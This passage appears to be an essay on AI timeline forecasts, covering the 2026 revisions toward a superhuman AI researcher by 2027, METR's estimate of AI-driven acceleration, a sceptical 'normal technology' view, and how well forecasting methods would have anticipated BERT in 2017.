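In August the dates hardly changed, but the method did. The project had relied on "time horizons", the research group METR's estimates of how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any would, and they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The time horizon was also hard to forecast. Planned Obsolescence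 (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026) had made a forecast for the whole year in mid-January, and by early March it already looked too low.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, made a much larger revision. It forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The update defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance before 2029. The November update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

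The main reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times as a plausible range, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7, or about 2^0.8. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

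| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the project's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

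Several of the methods draw on the same estimate or on figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's progress were at the low end of METR's range, the same arithmetic would make the part due to AI a factor of only 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues said they had published in a hurry and had reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong. They also used the forecast to argue for a pause in AI development. However, the project had reported earlier in the year that progress was slower than it had predicted, so it does not publish only evidence of fast progress.

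Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different view the same day in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. Clinical trials, for instance, could hold up new medicines even if AI greatly speeds up their discovery. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society, rather than with a separate species.

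Much of this is compatible with the project's forecast, which concerns what AI can do inside a laboratory rather than what happens outside it. The two conflict over how well AI can do research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. If that gap persists, extending trends from easily checked tasks would give too early a date for the superhuman researcher. But the trial tested whether agents could do research alone, while METR's estimate concerned a company where AI and people work together, so both findings could be true.

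The 2025 survey doesn't fit a simple version of either view. Forecasters who expected unusually fast progress did well on most benchmarks but predicted only about half of the companies' actual revenue, so customers adopted AI faster than even these forecasters expected. But revenue measures only what customers spend, and a hospital can pay for AI long before the AI improves its patients' treatment.

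### Each method in December 2017

The obvious questions for a forecasting contest about language AI in December 2017 would have concerned existing tests, such as SQuAD 1.1, name finding and film reviews. BERT raised the records on these tests by less than two points each, and made its largest gains on tests that did not yet exist at the time of the contest. Someone could therefore have scored well by extending past trends and learned nothing about the new method.

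Extrapolating loss would have helped only a little more. BERT's larger version used 6.4 times as much computing power as GPT. If the 2020 formula had been available and had applied to both models, it would have predicted a 9% lower loss for BERT (6.4^(−0.050) ≈ 0.91). On the inference test MNLI, BERT made 26% fewer errors than GPT. A forecaster could not have derived that figure from a 9% fall in loss, and the formula does not cover BERT's switch to filling in missing words.

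The value of expert judgement would have depended on which experts were asked. Oren Etzioni's October lecture left out the method behind ELMo, although ELMo came from his own institute. The researchers who built ELMo and ULMFiT knew results that most of the field had not seen, much like the forecaster who had seen GPT-4's score. A panel would have needed to include those few people and have some reason to give their answers extra weight.

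Taking the median of many forecasts cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but it keeps the mistakes everyone shares and gives little weight to knowledge that only a few forecasters have. In December 2017, there was little sign in either the common view or the published evidence that one fine-tuned model could beat models built for individual tasks.

Language models can now also make forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that their tournament scores have improved steadily each month, and that they improve further with software that lets the models search for evidence. In 2017, a model with such software would mostly have found the same published papers as everyone else.

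A more revealing question for the contest would have been whether a single pretrained model would set records on ten or more language tasks by the end of 2018. No model had come close, so forecasters who assumed no change and those who extended the trend would both have answered no.
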